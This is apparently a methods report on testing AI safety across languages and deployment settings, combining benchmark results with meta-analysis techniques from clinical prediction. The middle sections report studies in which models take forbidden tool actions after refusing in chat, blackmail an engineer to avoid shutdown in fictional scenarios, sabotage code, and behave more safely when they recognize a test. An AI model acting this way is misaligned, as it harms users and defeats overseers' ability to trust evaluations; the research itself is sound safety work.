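| Model | Rules and conversation in English | English rules, African-language conversation | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
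| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Language can't explain the differences in the first column, which shows English scores. Llama Guard, which has fixed categories of harm, scored only 50, while gpt-oss-safeguard, which can apply whatever rules it is given, scored over 95. Much of Llama Guard's failure is therefore probably due to a mismatch between its definitions of harm and the test's. However, CultureGuard also has fixed categories and did much better.

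11 of the 15 models did better with English rules than with translated ones when the conversation was in an African language. The clinic could therefore write its rules with local people but give them to the classifier in English, after testing both versions. Poor translation may explain part of this result. Abdullahi and colleagues removed low-scoring translations, but they based the cut-off on only four languages, with one native speaker reviewing 20 examples in each.

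A bigger weakness is that GPT-5 wrote the rules, although the experts wrote the questions. The benchmark measures how well classifiers follow country-specific rules, but not whether people in those countries would agree with the rules.

### Scoring the same answers under two rubrics

If two sites use different rubrics, a gap between their unsafe-response rates could come from the model's answers, the rubrics or both. Raters can separate these causes by scoring the answers from both sites under both rubrics. In an invented example, one site tests a model with 1,000 harmful requests in English, and a Kenyan site uses the same requests in Swahili. The Kenyan rubric might add a rule against urging a patient to tell her family about an HIV diagnosis when telling them could put her in danger.

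| Answers | Global rubric | Kenyan rubric |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Swahili | 4.5% | 7.0% |

If each site used only its own rubric, the developer would report 3% and 7%, a gap of 4 percentage points. There are two ways to divide it:

Answers first: (4.5 − 3.0) + (7.0 − 4.5) = 1.5 from the answers + 2.5 from the rubric

Rubric first: (7.0 − 4.0) + (4.0 − 3.0) = 3.0 from the answers + 1.0 from the rubric

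Neither order is more correct, so the developer should publish all four rates and report that the rubric accounts for 1.0 to 2.5 of the 4 points. If readers need a single figure, the average is 1.75 points. The clinic tolerates a rate up to 2 points higher than in English. These estimates would be within that limit under the global rubric (1.5 points) but over it under the Kenyan one (3.0 points), so the clinic has to choose the rubric before the test.

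The developer should also count the answers whose labels changed. Suppose 40 of the Swahili answers are unsafe under both rubrics, 5 only under the global one and 30 only under the Kenyan one. The rubric's effect on the Swahili rate is (30 − 5)/1,000, or 2.5 points. Because both rubrics apply to the same answers, the 95% margin depends mainly on the 35 changed labels:

1.96 × √[35 − (30 − 5)²/1,000] / 1,000 ≈ 1.1 percentage points

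The same raters should apply both rubrics, in random order. If Kenyans applied one and Canadians the other, the 2.5 points would also include differences between the raters. Someone should then read the 35 answers. If most of them break the rule about HIV, the clinic may be able to fix the problem with one line in its instructions to the model.

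## Testing the same behavior in different deployments

The clinic in Mombasa might begin with a model that only answers questions, and later let it read patients' records, book appointments and reorder prescriptions. The model, language and patients would stay the same, but the new deployment would count as a different site, where the earlier results might not hold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a general "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

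### What changes between a test and a product

Many safety tests send a single message to a model that has no tools and few instructions. A product can differ from this in at least seven ways, and a developer can test each one by changing it and holding the rest constant:

| What changes | How it could affect safety | How to vary it alone |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions, which the operator gives the model before any conversation | Pressure to be helpful or use tools may weaken refusals, while a reminder to check requests may strengthen them | Send the same requests with and without the operator's instructions |
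| Tools and the power to act | The model can do harm directly, and may have learned to refuse only in words | Switch the tools on and off, with the same request and instructions |
| Long conversations | Users can build up to a harmful request, and early instructions may lose their influence | Put the same final request after 0, 10 and 50 harmless exchanges |
| Retrieved documents | A document may supply harmful details or contain instructions of its own | Replace the document with a harmless one of the same length |
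| Vulnerable users | Advice that is safe for most people may harm this person | Ask the same question for users in different circumstances |
| Compression | Storing the model's numbers less precisely may damage refusals more than fluency | Run the full and compressed versions on the same prompts |
| Further training by a customer | New training may weaken earlier safety training | Run the same test just before and just after the training |

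Not all seven differences will matter at every site, and some sites will differ in other ways. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, recommend asking the people who will use, manage or be affected by a system what matters to them before choosing any tests. Their example is a rail company's hiring tool, which might influence recruiters just by putting some applications at the top of the list, an effect that a test of the model's answers alone would miss.

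The same customer training can also affect two models differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing different sets of values, then gave them identical training in how to behave. The models could still end up with different values. A customer who moves to a new version of a model and reuses its old training data should therefore repeat the safety test.

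### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Several studies from 2026 compare chat with tool use. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matching versions of harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, some for plain chat and some for a model with tools. An action counted as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, such as the rule against requesting protected health data. The table shows how often each model took an unsafe action on requests that it had refused in chat:

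| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe action after a chat refusal | With neutral instructions | With safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely as Llama to act on a request it had refused. Command R looks safest partly because it tends not to use tools at all. It used a tool for only 11% of all harmful requests, unsafely every time, and for only 40% of harmless ones.

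The chat and tool versions in this study also differed in wording, because the tool versions named specific tools. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) changed only whether the model had tools. They asked two older models to make bank transfers under a rule limiting each transfer to $1,000. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules. With tools, it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 63% of ordinary scenarios and 85% of ambiguous ones. The other model, Mistral 7B, gave rule-breaking advice without tools in 18% of scenarios of two types, although the paper's abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant without tools.

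Newer models also sometimes refuse in their final text after attempting the forbidden action. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found this in all six models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Changing only the system instructions moved the share of runs without a forbidden attempt by 21 percentage points for the most stable model and 57 for the least stable. However, in four of the six subject areas, any use of a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden, so a model could fail by looking something up before refusing.

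Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that blocked forbidden actions. It reduced leaks of personal information, but the models attempted forbidden actions just as often. The clinic should therefore count attempts separately from completed actions. If it counts only completed ones, a good result may be due entirely to the blocking software, which another deployment might not have.

### Lumen-bench

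In *Lumen-bench* (October 2026), Bonás, Laitz and colleagues varied language and system instructions together. They wrote 108 unethical workplace requests in Portuguese, such as hiding a patient's bad reaction to a drug or removing single mothers from a list of job candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated them into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. Each request came in six versions, one plain and five with social pressure, such as a claim that the legal department had approved it.

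The researchers gave 30 models 21 ordinary tools, for tasks such as filtering candidates, sending messages and deleting files. They ran every request under neutral instructions and under "ethical" ones, which added a short passage telling the model to refuse harmful requests. Each model went through 6,480 trials, for a total of 194,400. If a model used a tool to do more than read data, and gave the tool substantive details, a judge (OpenAI's o4-mini) decided whether the action was harmful. The judge's decision matters because some models used a tool defensively. For example, MiniMax M2.7 responded to a request to cover up a data breach by reporting it to the compliance department.

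The models took harmful actions in 2.8% of trials under the ethical instructions and 13.6% under the neutral ones. The results also varied by language:

| Language | Harmful actions, ethical instructions | Models worse / better than in English, ethical instructions | Models worse / better than in English, neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.4% | | |
| Portuguese | 2.0% | 14 / 5 | 13 / 11 |
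| Spanish | 2.0% | 10 / 8 | 22 / 4 |
| Mandarin | 3.0% | 7 / 9 | 19 / 7 |
| Hindi | 5.4% | 14 / 4 | 18 / 8 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, rates were significantly higher in Hindi and Portuguese than in English under the ethical instructions, and in Hindi and Spanish under the neutral ones. The neutral result for Hindi is less certain because it lost significance when Bonás and colleagues excluded six requests whose wording had changed during data collection.

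The Mandarin results show why it helps to compare each model with itself across languages. Under the ethical instructions, the average rate in Mandarin was twice that in English, but more models did better in Mandarin than did worse. Two Llama models made more than half of the substantive Mandarin tool calls. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, also took harmful actions in 1.2% of English trials and 40.2% of Hindi trials. Without those two models, the average gap between Hindi and English falls from 3.9 points to 2.0.

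The judge also checked for a "say-do gap", in which the model refuses or objects in its text but takes the harmful action anyway. It found one in 8.6% of the 16,822 cases with a substantive tool call, or less than 1% of all trials. The share was much higher for some models, reaching 50% for Llama 4 Scout. Some of these cases were not really refusals. Qwen3 14B, for instance, attempted to pay a bribe and then warned the user that bribery is prohibited. When the researchers replayed the actions in a simulated company, 69% of the say-do cases changed something there, so the objection often had no practical effect.

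The human checks were very limited. One author labeled 83 Portuguese cases without knowing which model had produced them. In 74 of these cases, the author agreed with the judge about whether the action was harmful, but the author confirmed only 14 of the 21 cases the judge had labeled say-do gaps. Adjusting for the judge's errors gives a say-do share of 12.9%, with a 95% interval from 4.9% to 24.1%. Nobody checked the judge's labels in Hindi or Mandarin, and no bilingual reviewers systematically checked the translations.

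Still, judge errors probably don't explain the language differences. A simpler measure, whether the model used any tool that could change something, needs no judge and supports the same four comparisons. A bad translation into Portuguese also can't explain the Portuguese result, although the English version of a request could differ in strength from the original.

Bonás and colleagues also gave the models 11 harmless tasks in every language, such as paying an authorized invoice. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 of its harmless trials and took no harmful actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 also took no harmful actions, but completed only 61 of the 110 harmless trials. Its lack of harmful actions is weaker evidence of good judgment, because it may partly come from a failure to use the tools. *AgentBoundary* (2026) used 2,787 sets of tasks to test whether systems could complete authorized work and stop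 hidden harm, and found none that was consistently good at both.

### Crossing language with deployment

A developer who has tested chat in Swahili and tools in English might hope to predict how the model will behave with tools in Swahili. A crossed design tests whether such a prediction works by running the same requests in every combination. Suppose the clinic finds these unsafe-response rates, counting harmful actions as unsafe responses:

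| | Chat only | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 6% |
| Swahili | 5% | 14% |

In English, tools add 3 percentage points. If they added the same amount in Swahili, the rate there would be 8%. The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

(14 − 5) − (6 − 3) = 6 percentage points.

Testing only the other three combinations would therefore have made the Swahili service look much safer than it is. If the interaction were near zero, with a narrow interval, the developer could test languages in chat and tools in English, then add the effects.

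The size and direction of the interaction can depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Tools double the English rate, so doubling the Swahili rate would give 10%, and the observed 14% is 1.4 times that. If the observed rate were 9%, the interaction would be positive in percentage points (1 point above the 8% expected if tools added as many points as in English) but negative as a ratio (0.9 times the 10% expected from doubling). The clinic should use the same scale it chose for its tolerated difference.

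Interactions also need a lot of data, because the uncertainty in all four rates adds up. If the requests in each combination are unrelated, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √[Σ p(1 − p) / n],

where the sum covers the four rates and n is the number of requests per combination. With 500 requests, the interaction here is 6 points plus or minus 4.4. With 200, the margin grows to 7 points, so the interval includes zero. The clinic should also run harmless requests in all four combinations, in case the model is simply failing to use its tools in one language.

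The Lumen-bench results suggest a similar interaction between language and instructions. Excluding the same two Llama models, the average gap between Spanish and English was 0.6 points under the ethical instructions and 3.5 points under the neutral ones. For Hindi, the gaps were 2.0 and 4.0 points. By contrast, Bonás and colleagues tested 40 interactions between language and social pressure, and none was significant after correction.

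Varying the parts of a deployment separately can show where a safety problem arises. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models harmful requests with a link to a web page that would help carry them out. They separately varied the language of the request, the page and the answer. On average, the models opened the page 46.9% of the time when the request was in English and 67.4% of the time when it was in one of six other languages, including Swahili and Igbo.

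In four commercial models, the rate for harmful requests rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo, while the rate for harmless requests stayed near 95% in both languages, so the models weren't just using tools more often. Translating only the page caused no consistent increase in harm, but requiring an answer in the page's language raised the share of harmful answers from 50% to 57% in those four models, mostly in Chinese and Hindi.

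Failures at the two stages can compound. GPT-4.1 opened the page for 46% of harmful English requests and gave harmful answers to 47% of those, or about 22% of all requests. In Igbo, it opened the page for 88% and gave harmful answers to 70% of those, or about 62% of all requests. These rates are high partly because Nawal and colleagues chose pages that directly assist with harm, so the clinic shouldn't expect rates this high in ordinary use.

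Translating the request often made harm less common in the smaller models after the page was opened, mostly because the models misunderstood the request. When these models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40% of the harmless answers that Nawal and colleagues examined were genuine refusals.

### Ratings with and without knowledge of the user

*Safe for Whom?* measured how much safety ratings depend on who receives an answer. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and personal finance. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer from 1 (dangerous) to 7 (very safe), first for a generic user and then for a user with a specific profile. Healthcare and finance professionals had written the profiles to represent low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

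For highly vulnerable users, the typical rating of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"), so the first rating overstated how safe the answers were for them. For users with low vulnerability, the typical rating stayed about the same or rose slightly.

A second experiment tested whether users could avoid this problem by describing their circumstances. The researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to each question and collected new answers. Ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the ratings given without considering the user. Choosing facts that professionals considered important worked no better than choosing facts that users said they would share, mainly because the two lists were nearly the same.

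The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. No experts checked the judge, and a judge told that a user is vulnerable might lower its rating even when the answer is fine. A developer could test for this by including answers that experts consider safe for that user. The clinic could also give its human raters a short patient profile with each answer.

### Whether safety training carries over

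A developer that finds a problem in a new deployment can train the model on similar cases and test it again. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) show why a better score on the second test may be weak evidence that the problem is fixed. They studied fictional scenarios in which Claude acts as an agent and could pursue its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 had used chat without tools. They concluded that this training was enough for models that people mostly used in chat, but not for agents.

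They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved across three such scenarios. The amounts are in tokens, the word fragments that models process:

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
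| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Chats in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits covering a wider range of misbehavior. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in these audits, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

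A test stops being external validation once a developer has trained the model on similar cases. If a clinic's supplier trains a model on Swahili translations of a public benchmark, the clinic needs different prompts to find out whether the model has improved.

Other training also carried over to the agent scenarios. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety training helped a little, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Companies often rename the model in their products, so a test should use the name that customers will see.

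Anthropic got these results on its own models, mostly smaller ones. Success in a few scenarios doesn't rule out other failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in additional test scenarios.

### When a model recognizes a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Clues might include an invented company, a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave or a prompt from a published benchmark. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the risk that models would recognize a published prompt by using models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail scenario. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the results will be too favorable, and a larger test will make the estimate more precise without correcting this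 bias.

Recognition can also distort comparisons between sites. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests when it thinks it is in a test and 5% when it doesn't, in both English and Swahili. It recognizes 90% of the English test prompts but only 50% of the Swahili ones, and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests in each language. The rates would be

English test: 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 5% = 1.4%

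Swahili test: 0.50 × 1% + 0.50 × 5% = 3.0%

Real use in either language: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 5% = 4.8%.

The tests would make the model look twice as unsafe in Swahili as in English, although real users would face the same rate of unsafe behavior in both languages. They would also underestimate that rate by a factor of 3.4 in English and 1.6 in Swahili.

A developer can look for this effect by changing only the details that suggest a prompt is a test. It could replace obviously invented names and addresses with realistic ones, keep the harmful request the same, and see whether the unsafe-response rate rises. It could also ask the model to sort test prompts from real messages, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2, and report the results for each language and deployment. Neither check is conclusive, because a model may recognize a test without revealing it. Unless the developer can show that recognizing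 a test makes little difference to the model's behavior, it should limit its claim to behavior under test conditions and gather the rest of the evidence by monitoring the model after release.

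## Combining results from several sites

A developer that has tested a model at several sites often needs to know how it will behave at one it hasn't tested. Suppose the clinic's supplier has unsafe-response rates for five languages, and the clinic wants to add a sixth. The average of the five rates is a poor guide to the sixth because it doesn't show how much the rates vary between languages. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) point out in *DEPART* that multilingual benchmarks still mostly report one score per language and an unweighted average.

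A model that is accurate on average can still make large errors in some populations. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, that was validated in 12 studies. On average, the model was almost perfect, predicting 1.02 times as many cases as doctors found. But the 95% prediction interval for this ratio in a new population ran from 0.38 to 2.72.

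### Eight models for COVID-19 deaths

de Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, tested eight models on the records of 46,914 hospital patients in 18 countries. More than half of the patients were Mexican, so a single combined dataset would mainly have described Mexico. The researchers instead measured each model's performance in each cohort, usually a hospital or a country, and then pooled the results. These are the three models with the highest pooled c-statistics, including the Wang clinical model, which Van Calster and colleagues used as an example:

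| Model | Cohorts | Pooled c-statistic (95% confidence interval) | 95% prediction interval | Pooled O/E (95% confidence interval) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | 6 | 0.80 (0.75–0.84) | 0.72–0.86 | 0.71 (0.45–1.11) | 0.21–2.39 |
| Wang clinical model | 24 | 0.77 (0.73–0.80) | 0.63–0.87 | 0.65 (0.52–0.82) | 0.23–1.89 |
| Xie model | 9 | 0.75 (0.68–0.80) | 0.58–0.86 | 0.96 (0.59–1.55) | 0.21–4.28 |

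The confidence interval for the average over cohorts narrows as researchers add cohorts. The prediction interval also includes the real differences between cohorts, so it stays wide however many cohorts they add. If the Wang model predicts 100 deaths at a new hospital, the prediction interval for the actual number runs from 23 to 189. The Xie model has the best average O/E ratio of the three models but also the widest prediction interval for that ratio.

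The same method works across languages. *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (2026) pooled eight collections of recordings from people with a speech disorder. Each speech measure correlated with severity in the same direction in every collection, but the prediction intervals for two measures included correlations in the opposite direction.

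### Random-effects pooling step by step

A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that each site has its own true rate and that these rates vary around an average. It therefore separates real differences between sites from chance. For k languages, with e unsafe answers out of n in each, the steps are as follows:

1. Convert each rate to log-odds, also called the logit scale: y = ln[e / (n − e)].
2. Calculate the sampling variance of each estimate: v = 1/e + 1/(n − e).
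3. Estimate the between-language variance, τ². The DerSimonian-Laird method starts with weights w = 1/v and the weighted average m = Σwy / Σw. It then measures how far the languages are from that average, Q = Σw(y − m)², and calculates τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σw − Σw²/Σw], or 0 if the result is negative.
4. Calculate new weights, w* = 1/(v + τ²), and the pooled mean, μ = Σw*y / Σw*. Its standard error is SE = 1/√Σw*.
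5. Calculate the 95% confidence interval for the average: μ ± 1.96 × SE.
6. Calculate the 95% prediction interval for a new language: μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²), where t comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom.
7. Convert the results back to rates: exp(x) / [1 + exp(x)].

Intervals calculated on the log-odds scale can't include negative rates. The scale also suits c-statistics. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, simulated validation studies and found that c-statistics often had a skewed distribution across studies, while their log-odds were much closer to the normal distribution that the method assumes. They recommend a plain logarithm for O/E ratios.

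The method has trouble with rare events because the log-odds are undefined for a language with no unsafe answers. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the counts. Lin and Xu (2020), in *Arcsine-based transformations for meta-analysis of proportions*, instead recommend a mixed model, which uses the counts directly and needs no such fix. But the model may fail to produce a result when there are fewer than about ten sites or events.

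The developer should correct each rate for the judge's errors before pooling, and use the variance of the corrected rate. Dividing that variance by [θ(1 − θ)]² puts it on the log-odds scale. In the invented Swahili example, where the judge missed 40% of unsafe answers, v would be about 0.08, compared with 0.02 for the raw rate. The model version and the deployment should also be the same for every language, or τ² will include differences between versions and deployments.

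### Five languages and a sixth

Suppose the supplier tested 500 harmful prompts in each of five languages:

| Language | Unsafe answers | Rate | y | v | w | w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2% | −3.89 | 0.102 | 9.8 | 1.20 |
| B | 15 | 3% | −3.48 | 0.069 | 14.6 | 1.25 |
| C | 20 | 4% | −3.18 | 0.052 | 19.2 | 1.28 |
| D | 40 | 8% | −2.44 | 0.027 | 36.8 | 1.32 |
| E | 75 | 15% | −1.73 | 0.016 | 63.8 | 1.34 |

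The first weights give an average of −2.43 and a Q of 78.4. If all five languages had the same true rate, Q would be about 4. The between-language variance is

τ² = (78.4 − 4) / (144.1 − 42.3) = 0.73.

With the new weights, the pooled mean is −2.92 and its standard error is 0.396. Converted back, the pooled rate is 5.1%. The two intervals are

Confidence interval: −2.92 ± 1.96 × 0.396 = −3.69 to −2.14, or 2.4% to 10.5%

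Prediction interval: −2.92 ± 3.18 × √(0.73 + 0.157) = −5.91 to 0.08, or 0.3% to 52%.

An analyst who ignored the between-language variance would stop at the first average, which converts to 8.1%, with a confidence interval of 7.0% to 9.4%. This interval is narrow, and only language D's rate falls within it. Language E would also get 44% of the weight, just because it has the most unsafe answers.

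The best single guess for the sixth language is 5.1%, but the clinic can't rely on it. The same calculation gives about a 50% chance that the rate exceeds the clinic's limit of 5%, and about a 25% chance that it exceeds 10%. The upper limit of 52% is a calculated bound, not an observed rate, and it is so high partly because five languages provide little information about how much languages vary.

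Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between languages, so more prompts in the same five languages would hardly narrow the prediction interval. With 20 languages and the same spread between them, the interval would narrow to between just under 1% and about 26%. But the clinic would learn far more by testing the sixth language. If 500 prompts there produced 20 unsafe answers, the 95% interval for that language's rate of unsafe answers would be 2.6% to 6.1%.

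### Leaving out one language at a time

Internal-external cross-validation checks how well results carry over to a new site, using only data from sites already tested. In medicine, researchers set aside one hospital or country, build the prediction model on the others, and test it on the one they set aside. They repeat this until they have set aside each site once. *Developing clinical prediction models* gives the example of models for HIV patients in Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi, which researchers tested by leaving out one country at a time. Collins and colleagues stress that researchers have to repeat every step of building the model without the omitted site. The final model then uses all the data.

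A developer can test a guard classifier this way by training it and choosing its cut-off without one language, then testing it on that language. The developer should also remove translations of the test prompts from the data in the other languages, because a classifier that has seen a prompt in Hindi may recognize it in Bengali.

The developer usually can't retrain the chat model for every language, but it can leave out languages when forecasting the unsafe-response rate. For the five invented languages, the results are:

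| Language left out | Forecast from the other four | Observed | Observed / forecast | τ² of the other four | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.4% | 2% | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.2% to 74% |
| B | 5.9% | 3% | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% to 77% |
| C | 5.5% | 4% | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.1% to 81% |
| D | 4.5% | 8% | 1.8 | 1.20 | 0.02% to 90% |
| E | 3.9% | 15% | 3.9 | 0.37 | 0.2% to 44% |

All five observed rates are inside their prediction intervals, but the intervals are so wide that this proves little. The forecast errors are more useful. A supplier that had tested only the first four languages would have forecast a rate of 3.9% in language E, with a confidence interval for the average of 2.1% to 7.1%. Its users would have faced a rate nearly four times the forecast.

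Leaving out one language is an easy test if a close relative stays in. Suppose D and E are the only two languages from their family. If both are left out, the forecast falls to 3.0% and τ² to 0.05, so languages seem hardly to differ. The developer should therefore leave out whole families if the sixth language belongs to a new family. Leaving out single languages is enough only if the service will expand to relatives of languages it already covers.

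Published tests on languages left out of training are encouraging, but some are easier because they use languages similar to those in training. Bramhecha and colleagues found that their guard classifier's F1 score was only about 4% to 8% lower in left-out languages, but these languages, such as Nepali and Konkani, are Indic like the training languages. *CultureGuard* (2025) reports similar performance on seen and unseen languages in a set of 20. Going from two training languages to four helped a lot, and adding more helped less. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), safety training reduced successful attacks almost as much in 16 left-out languages as in those it included. Statistical models that predict safety results can also be tested on left-out languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a c-statistic of 0.875 for a model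 fitted without any results from the language it was predicting.

Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, describe a study that combined models from several healthcare databases and tested them on a database that had been left out. Combining the models improved discrimination, but calibration was still poor. A guard classifier might similarly rank messages well in a new language but still need a different cut-off.

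### Checking the assumptions

The prediction interval assumes that the tested languages are a random sample from a group that includes the next language. But researchers choose languages that have available translators, good translation software or existing benchmarks. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a finding that even Chinese, the second most studied language in safety research, gets about a tenth as much research as English. If the five tested languages all have plenty of text, the interval may be too optimistic for a language with little text.

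The developer could instead list every language it might support, group them by family and amount of available text, and choose some at random from each group. If the tests are already done, the developer should say which kinds of languages they cover. Cross-validation doesn't make up for missing kinds of languages, because it can leave out only languages that someone has tested. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* gives the same warning about types of hospitals that are missing from a dataset.

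Related languages often share a script, vocabulary and training text, so their results tend to be similar rather than independent. Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven models in up to 63 languages and found that features such as script, family and distance from English explained 79% of the variation in accuracy between languages on tests of understanding and 92% on tests of reasoning. These tests didn't measure safety, and some of the fit may be due to chance because there are many scripts and families. But if safety follows a similar pattern, five related languages provide much less evidence than five unrelated ones.

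A multilevel model can take this into account. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) used one because many of its results came from the same studies. For languages, the model might be

log-odds(unsafe answer) = μ + family effect + language effect + prompt effect.

When a developer predicts results for a new language in a family it has already tested, the main uncertainty is the language effect. If the family is also new, the family effect is unknown too, so the prediction interval is wider. Estimating both kinds of variation takes several families with several languages each, so the five invented languages would not be enough.

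Five languages are too few to estimate τ², the variance between languages, precisely. In *Methods to estimate the between-study variance and its uncertainty in meta-analysis*, Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015) recommend the Q-profile method for confidence intervals. For the five invented languages, it gives an interval from 0.22 to about 6. The choice of estimator matters much less here. Veroniki and colleagues compared 16 ways to estimate τ² and consider the Paule-Mandel method a better choice than DerSimonian-Laird, but the two give similar estimates for these languages, 0.69 and 0.73 respectively.

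Real results have the same problem. In the 2023 test of GPT-4 by Yong and colleagues, rates ranged from 16% to 53% across Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. Pooling them gives a prediction interval of about 2% to 94%, which is too wide to be of much use. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* (de Jong, Moons and colleagues, 2021) warns that no available method reliably estimates the variance from fewer than ten sites.

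The confidence interval for the average is also too narrow when there are few sites. Snell and colleagues recommend the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method, which widens the interval in the example from 2.4%–10.5% to 1.8%–13.6%.

Prediction intervals are harder to fix. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the t distribution in step 6 an ad hoc modification. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, found that with few studies, such intervals often covered less than 95% of true values on average. The parametric bootstrap method covered about 95% on average, even with three to five studies. But in one simulation with five studies, 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of true values, while a few covered only 20% to 60%. A developer therefore can't assume that 95% of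 future languages will fall inside the one interval it has calculated.

Newer methods also aim for the right average coverage. The method in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) typically achieved this with more than three studies. The method in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) matched or improved on the coverage of earlier methods, usually with only slightly wider intervals. With fewer than ten languages, a developer should use one of these methods or the parametric bootstrap, and still treat the result as rough.

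The standard formulas for averaging results across sites treat the sampling errors as independent. But if every language uses translations of the same 500 prompts, and those prompts happen to be unusually hard, all the rates will be too high together. The formulas leave out this shared error, so they make the average look more certain than it is.

The prompt effect in the multilevel model accounts for this. The developer then has to average the predicted rates over all the prompts, because μ describes only a typical prompt. A simpler method is to resample the prompts many times, keeping all translations of a prompt together, and recalculate the average each time. *The Right Byte First* (2026), a study of text encodings, did this with 200 sentences in 17 languages. The interval from resampling applies only to the languages tested, so it can't replace a prediction interval for a new language.

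## Finding out why a site's result differs

*Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, 2022), the study mentioned earlier, tested 104 cardiovascular models on patients from clinical trials, in 158 model-trial pairs. The median c-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Trial participants must meet strict criteria, so they tend to be more alike than ordinary patients. Part of the fall would therefore have happened even if every model had been perfect.

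Gulati and colleagues used the model-based c-statistic to separate the two causes. This is the c-statistic that the model would have in the new patients if its predicted risks were exactly right, and it is calculated from those predictions alone, without the patients' real outcomes. For example, suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 10% risk of death and half have a 50% risk. A model that predicts these risks correctly has a c-statistic of 0.74. At a second hospital, half of the patients have a 20% risk and half have a 40% risk. The average risk is still 30% and the model's predictions are still exactly right, but its c-statistic is only 0.62.

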